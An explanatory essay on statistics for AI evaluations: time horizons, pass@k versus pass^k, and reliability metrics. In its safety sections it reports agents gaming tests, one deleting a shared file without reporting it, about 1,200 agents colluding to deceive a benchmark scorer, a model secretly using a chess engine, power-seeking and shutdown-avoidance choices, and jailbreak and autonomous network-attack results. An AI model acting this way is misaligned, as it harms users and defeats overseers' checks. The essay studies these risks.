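The 90.8% probably overstates human accuracy as well, and a new group of raters would probably score somewhat lower on the final seeds. The researchers kept only seeds that at least three of the four raters had answered correctly, and some of those correct answers will have been lucky. Before this filter and a later check for flawed prompts, the raters' accuracy was 80.3%.

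Nobody asked the raters to answer a whole family, let alone four times, so there is no human score for family pass^4. But getting all 16 answers right requires getting the first one right, so if the variants are as hard for the raters as the seeds, raters who are right 90.8% of the time can't score above 90.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is above that limit. If the raters' mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time.

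People also make mistakes on SimpleBench, another test of easy questions, which has more than 200 text questions about everyday situations. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people are generally more reliable than the best models on easy questions.

However, people and models make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were among their weakest at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found especially easy. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Models did no better on seeds that all four raters solved (89% correct) than on seeds that one rater missed (93%). Users who expect a model to succeed at whatever they find easy, as many did in the experiments on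 demonstrations, will therefore be surprised most often by its mistakes on tasks with pictures.

### What survives the objections

The selection of prompts makes the absolute scores hard to apply elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why the same model does better on the same prompts with more reasoning. Regardless of the selection, the best models of November 2026 still failed some questions that most people answered correctly in about a minute. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the 86 families whose seeds all four raters had solved, the gap between "at least once" and "every time" barely changed, ranging from 7.0 to 80.6 points.

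Someone with a single question should still go by pass@1. Family pass^4 is closer to the experience of someone who needs a model to get every job in a batch of similar ones right, such as counting the stock in a set of photographs. The score for a different batch could be much higher or lower.

Asking a model each question several times and taking the most common answer may reduce errors if the model has mixed results, as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does. It would hardly help with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores imply that after a wrong answer, a second attempt at the same prompt would also be wrong about 96% of the time. If the two answers differed, the user might notice the mistake but would rarely have the correct answer. Somebody using the model to count stock would do better to check a sample of the photographs by eye.

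## Long tasks and the choice of a 50% success threshold

Most people could answer each of Google DeepMind's questions in about a minute. A longer job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task has 100 steps, all of them have to go right, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

0.99^100 = 36.6%.

A model that gets each step right 96.2% of the time completes the task once in fifty attempts. To complete it 99 times in 100, the model could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

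The best-known measure of how agents cope with longer tasks is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes.

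The tasks described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. Each has to be one coherent job, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

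METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

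The agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. They then fit a curve that gives the probability of success for a task of length t:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β).

T is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve equals 80%.

A 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% success rate, a second attempt at a failed task would succeed only about one time in six.

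### The latest figures and their precision

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also puts the doubling time of the horizon at roughly 3.6 months.

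"About a working week" is vague, and the figures for earlier models in 2026 were already very uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and METR (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

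By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should make such measurements more reliable, although timing people on longer tasks costs more.

The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike cancels out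 of a trend, so METR's graph is much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what one agent can do.

Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

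### Ord's constant failure rate

A user who needs more than a 50% chance of success has to know how quickly success improves on shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so that the agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute of human work. If it gets through a minute with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability q^t. The 50% horizon T is the length at which q^T = 1/2, which gives

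success = 2^(−t/T).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, 25% for a twenty-hour task and 12.5% for a thirty-hour task. Its failure rate stays constant throughout a task, so if it has worked for five hours without failing, its chance of getting through the next ten is still 50%.

To find the longest task an agent can complete with a required success rate s, turn the formula round:

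t = T × log₂(1/s).

For 80% success, t is 0.322 times the horizon, and for 99% it is 0.0145 times. A model with a ten-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of just under 9 minutes. Its success rate would fall to one in fifty on tasks of about 56 hours.

The formula can also convert METR's confidence intervals into chances of success on a task of a given length. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model would have a 21% chance of completing a 12-hour task at the low end of that range and an 88% chance at the high end.

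### Where the formula fits and where it fails

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's 80% horizons for GPT-5 and the earlier OpenAI model o3. As a test, the table compares these and the first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 with what the 50% horizons imply.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon implied by Ord's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
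| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

The formula is too optimistic each time. For o3 it is tolerable as a rough guide, but for Opus 4.6 it is wrong by a factor of more than four. (METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so this compares one curve with another. It doesn't directly count successes on tasks of those lengths.)

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

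success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

With k = 1, this is the original formula. With k below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6, with little change as models improved. The difference is large for anyone who needs high reliability. For a ten-hour horizon, the two versions give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
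|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56 hours | 179 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |

The new version gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it gives 2 hours 12 minutes, which is still twice METR's figure.

A model's 80% horizon can vary widely for the same 50% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours with a constant failure rate, about 6 hours with k = 0.6, and under 3 hours if the ratio between the two horizons is the same as for Opus 4.6.

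Failure rates appear to fall partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant on each kind of task, but over time a growing share of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average rate falls. This agent has a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. Ord's original formula would give an 80% horizon of just under an hour for the same 50% horizon.

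Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the original formula leaves out. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps cause it to fail. It then completes 100 steps 90.5% of the time instead of 36.6%. The proof-writing system h1 can repair its mistakes this way, but a customer-service agent can't undo a mistaken refund as easily.

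People's success rates seem to fall less than agents' on very long tasks. Hamilton estimates k for humans at about 0.37. If a person and an agent both had a ten-hour horizon, the person would complete a 40-hour task about 31% of the time and the agent about 20%. On very short tasks, the agent would be more reliable.

### What *Beyond pass@1* found on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model made three attempts at each task with a plain scaffold and three with a scaffold that let it keep notes. With the plain scaffold, average pass@1 fell and then levelled off.

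| Time a person needs | Average pass@1 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would with a constant failure rate. For Qwen3 30B, they treat tasks in the third row as four times as long as those in the first, which gives an expected success rate of 0.758^4 = 33%, well above the measured 22.2%. But tasks in the third row take at least 30 minutes and those in the first take at most five, so they are at least six times as long, and the expected rate is at most 0.758^6 = 19%. Tasks in the bottom row are at least 24 times as long as the shortest ones, so with a constant failure rate DeepSeek V3 would succeed on at most 17% of them, but it scored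 79.8%. When task length is measured in human time, as METR and Ord measure it, these results support a declining failure rate.

The paper attributes the supposed acceleration to the tendency of one error to lead to others. That tendency may well exist, but for a given error rate per step, it would make success more common. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always fail together, because the errors then occur in fewer attempts.

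The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. On software tasks, the average share of subtasks completed (weighted by importance) fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Agents read faster than people, so the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail.

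Scores on short tasks also didn't reliably predict which model would do better on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B was one point behind Qwen3 30B on the shortest tasks and 20 points ahead on the longest. The note-keeping scaffold improved none of the ten models' results on the longer tasks and worsened six. These are all older open models, and the study limited the text each attempt could use, which may have cut off some long attempts, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026.

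Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and suggest this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short tasks. Splitting alone wouldn't do that, because every part has to succeed. If a task is split into four independent parts, each with a 92.9% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.929^4 = 74.5%, lower than for the undivided task. Checking each part and retrying failures would help. With a perfect checker and one independent retry per part, the chance of completing the whole task rises to 98%.

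### Why METR uses 50%

METR says it can't accurately measure a 99% horizon, even though one would seem more helpful because much useful work needs higher reliability than 50%. METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to do them. Faulty tasks would also distort the result far more. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%, but the same bug barely affects the length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

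The choice of curve also matters more at 99%. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's. The data don't show which curve is right, so a published 99% horizon would depend mostly on which one the evaluator chose.

METR also wants a number it can follow from year to year. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success thresholds. This is a good argument for using 50% to track progress, but it doesn't help a user much, because two horizons can grow at the same rate while one remains a small fraction of the other.

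### What users can hand over

METR rejects the common misreading that an agent with a ten-hour horizon can take over ten hours of someone's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph on social media and suggesting, often outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR's human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and agents did worse on messier ones. Agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

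Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons he estimates from the METR trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect, since he derives the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index. Still, a factor of 33 is too large for the choice of curve to explain. If OpenAI's internal horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about a year and a half to grow by that factor, but Naam finds that it has been growing much more slowly.

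A 50% success rate can still be useful. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, the agent's attempt costs almost nothing, and the person checks the result and does the task by hand if the result is wrong. Using the agent saves time on average if the check takes less than five hours, which is 50% of ten hours. At a success rate of one in fifty, the check would have to take less than 12 minutes. This assumes that the check is always right and that a failed attempt does no damage.

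Some work can't be checked quickly. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers had to assess the designs to find out whether any were useful. According to Newsroom America, they judged that none were.

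## Safety tests, where one success in many tries can be enough

In most of the cases so far, a low success rate was bad news because the person running the model wanted it to succeed. Safety tests often count events that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as a break-in to a company's network. A low pass@1, such as 2%, can give false comfort here because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If failed attempts do the attacker little harm, the risk depends on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in the k attempts the attacker can make. For p = 0.02 and fifty attempts, this is 64%.

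Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests uses jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, in this case biological weapons. The published score is the "chance of a break within one attempt", which is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who tried fifty different jailbreaks like those in the test, picking each at random, would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. This is true even if a few jailbreaks always work and the rest never do. In that case, repeating a single jailbreak fifty times would work less often, but an attacker who found one that always worked could reuse it and share it.

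A model that refuses a task will sometimes do it when asked again. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, and that testers got past these refusals with a small number of repeat attempts.

### Complete break-ins on AISI's test networks

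AISI also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would have a 66% chance of at least one takeover in three attempts and a 97% chance in ten.

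AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. Three successes are enough to support that conclusion, regardless of the seven failures. AISI would not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the test range had no defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts.

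Ten attempts are much less informative if they all fail. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range. A model with p = 0.02 would fail ten times in a row 82% of the time, so ten attempts would usually miss a success rate that a patient attacker could exploit. The average number of steps completed can give some warning. If the runs stop at many different steps, another run might finish by luck, but if they all stop at the same step, more attempts may not help.

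AISI has since repeated the test and built harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the April version could not complete. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run.

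| Range | Model | Complete successes | 95% Wilson interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
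| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. If two models with the same 45% success rate each made ten attempts, their totals would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. Success rates there are so high that pass@1 and pass@k are both close to 100%, so it hardly matters which one AISI reports.

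The time an attack takes also depends on the number of attempts. The headline figure in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and someone who runs the model once should expect something like that. But an attacker can start 12 runs at the same time and stop them all when the first one succeeds. That would take about five hours, so the headline time is fair for this threat, but it would cost about $600 rather than $50 if all 12 runs spent money at the same rate.

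Repeating a test doesn't correct a mistake that affects every run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a set-up error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so they effectively began with a foothold in the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This seems right for the models' abilities, but the success rate against a real company could be much lower than 12 out of 12.

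Some testers publish both kinds of score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on its challenges with real software and hardware, including 39% on the hard ones. For another set, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The second kind of score is closer to what an attacker would get, but readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret it.

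### Rare misbehaviour over many runs

An agent can also do harm when there is no attacker. Each job counts as an attempt, so if a company gives an agent thousands of jobs a day, a kind of misbehaviour that almost never happens in testing may happen every week.

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, cheating in 0.8% of runs. If runs are independent and all have this rate, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is

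1 − 0.992^100 = 55%.

In 1,000 runs, at least one case is almost certain (99.97%), and the average number is eight.

The rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so 1,000 runs might contain from 12 to 78 cases of cheating on average.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is also an average over 25 scenarios. The model could be cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating often, and most other companies would never see it.

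Agents that communicate don't misbehave independently. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scoring program. If misbehaviour spreads like this, the same average rate produces fewer incidents, but each involves many agents. The formula would then overstate the chance of having any incident, and it would not measure how large an incident could be.

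### Why test rates don't carry over to ordinary use

Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that many ordinary jobs don't. The rate of cheating can also change completely with the wording of a task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a game of chess would test "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added that the ability had to come from the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of five attempts, so neither result shows how often it cheats in general.

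*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Forbidding specific kinds of cheating and threatening automatic failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although stricter instructions increased cheating in four models. The rate may also depend on how carefully someone looks for cheating. Without any instruction against it, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench. The first figure is a share of passes and the second is a share of all logs, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

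The rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower than in these tests, because there is less temptation, or higher, because users give vaguer instructions. Reports from users can't settle this. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows the total number of runs, as is also true of the announcements of mathematical results.

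### Forecasting what a small test will miss

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, but users will send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the results of a small test to predict those of a much larger one.

The researchers estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did so once. They call this the elicitation probability, which is the same as the per-attempt success rate, p. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a p of one in 10,000. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without running the model thousands of times.

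Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n reaches, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−log Q(n) = a·n^(−b),

where a and b are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the small test. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same kind of curve for pass@k, but n here counts different prompts, while k counted attempts at one problem.

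Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, meaning at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Then −log Q(n), using natural logarithms, falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a p of about 0.6% and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful answer, but 100,000 prompts from users would include one that produces a harmful answer about once in fifty tries.

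The researchers tested these forecasts on prompts that asked for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

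However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of the errors were smaller than one power of ten, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points.

In a more realistic test, the researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted answers that contained a key term. They correctly forecast whether the highest p would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. They also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, given different background instructions from a developer. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but it was 14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the small test had pushed p above 50%.

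The method also relies on only ten prompts, so a different small test can produce a quite different forecast. It assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers change theirs when they learn what works. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think that forecasting for billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation, but a billion prompts is a million times as many as 1,000. I would treat such a forecast as a reason to investigate a problem, but not as evidence that a model is safe.

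### What limits an attacker

Repeated attempts are often inexpensive. AISI's comparison of open and closed models put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fifty runs would cost about $4,250 with the first and $60 with the second. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than the Claude models did, and a low price per attempt doesn't help if the model can't complete the task.

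An attacker also needs to recognize a success. This is easy after a break-in, because the attacker can see the files. It is much harder for a non-expert who asks how to make a weapon, because a jailbreak can produce a confident but wrong answer. The non-expert may accept that answer, and this kind of false acceptance, which was a problem for programmers, protects the public here.

Attackers also differ in skill. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. If each message had been equally likely to succeed, nearly everyone who sent a few hundred would have had at least one break. Some of the participants without one may have given up early, but the best attackers probably succeed more often than the average rate, and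 beginners less often.

The most important limit may be that defenders notice failed attempts. When AISI used models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, basic alerts missed the agents' activity, but more advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of leading defenders to shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

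p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 17%, however many attempts they plan to make. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the limit rises to about 81%. With good monitoring, the success rate of a single attempt therefore matters even when an attacker is willing to try many times.

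Monitoring at one company doesn't protect the others, though. An attacker who makes one attempt at each of 1,000 companies, with an average success rate of 2%, will break into 20 of them on average. This is true whether all the companies are equally hard to attack or 20 are defenceless and the rest are secure.

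## Reports that describe what users will experience

Most of the scores so far measure how often a model succeeds. Someone about to rely on an agent also needs to know whether a request that worked today will work tomorrow, how much its wording matters, whether the agent can tell when it has failed, and how much damage a failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately, under the headings of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers, at Princeton University, borrowed the four headings from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a first version in February 2026 and a corrected one in June.

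### Twelve measurements of each agent

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Heading | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all end the same way |
| | Action mix | Whether they use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether they use similar amounts of time and money |
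| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined |
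| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The last row distinguishes between agents with the same success rate. In the paper's example, two agents that manage files both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

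The June version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the requests, simulated tool failures and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and used a second model, GPT-4o, to check for broken rules.

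### What the consistency scores mean

If p̂ is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded,

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four of the five have the same result, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over tasks.

The February version used a different formula, and four readers independently noticed that it was wrong. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website with the latest results, the old formula gave a task zero unless all its attempts had the same outcome. The mistaken score was still easy to interpret as the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome.

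The corrected score takes some arithmetic to interpret. With five attempts per task, the share of pairs of attempts that disagree is

0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency).

Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports 62.8% accuracy on GAIA and an outcome consistency of 0.60. With two attempts at the same question, one therefore succeeds and the other fails 25% of the time. The first attempt is the successful one in half of those cases, so the model is right both times on 62.8 − 12.5 = 50% of questions (pass^2) and at least once on 62.8 + 12.5 = 75% (pass@2). Most readers will find these percentages easier to use than "0.60".

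An agent that usually fails can also have a high outcome consistency. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The least accurate agent would be right twice in a row on about 8% of questions, and the most accurate on about 74%. A model that succeeded once in fifty tries on every task would score higher than both, at about 0.92.

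The metrics for actions compare pairs of attempts. For action order, the researchers count the changes needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divide by the length of the longer list and subtract the average result from 1. Suppose an agent checks the stock, charges the card and ships the order on one attempt, but charges the card before checking the stock on the next. Turning one list into the other takes two changes, and each list has three actions, so the score for order is 0.33. The score for the mix of actions is 1 because both attempts contain the same actions. If the second attempt were interrupted right after the charge, the customer could have paid for something the shop doesn't have.

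For resources, the score is

e^(−CV),

where CV is the standard deviation of the time or money used, divided by its average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average. A company that pays for each attempt would need to allow for that in its budget.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would get a perfect consistency score, and so would a programming model that repeated the same wrong solution fifty times.

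### How well an agent's confidence predicts failure

To measure calibration, the researchers sort N tasks into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b. Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence on 50 tasks and gets 30 right (60%), then claims 60% confidence on another 50 and gets 25 right (50%). The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80.

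A calibrated agent may still give no useful warning of failure. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but the user can't tell which answers to distrust. Discrimination measures this as the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. In the example with 100 tasks, discrimination would be only 0.55, counting ties as half.

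On GAIA, the most accurate agent scored 0.57 for discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. The highest score was 0.80, and one of the agents that reached it answered only a third of the questions correctly. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures.

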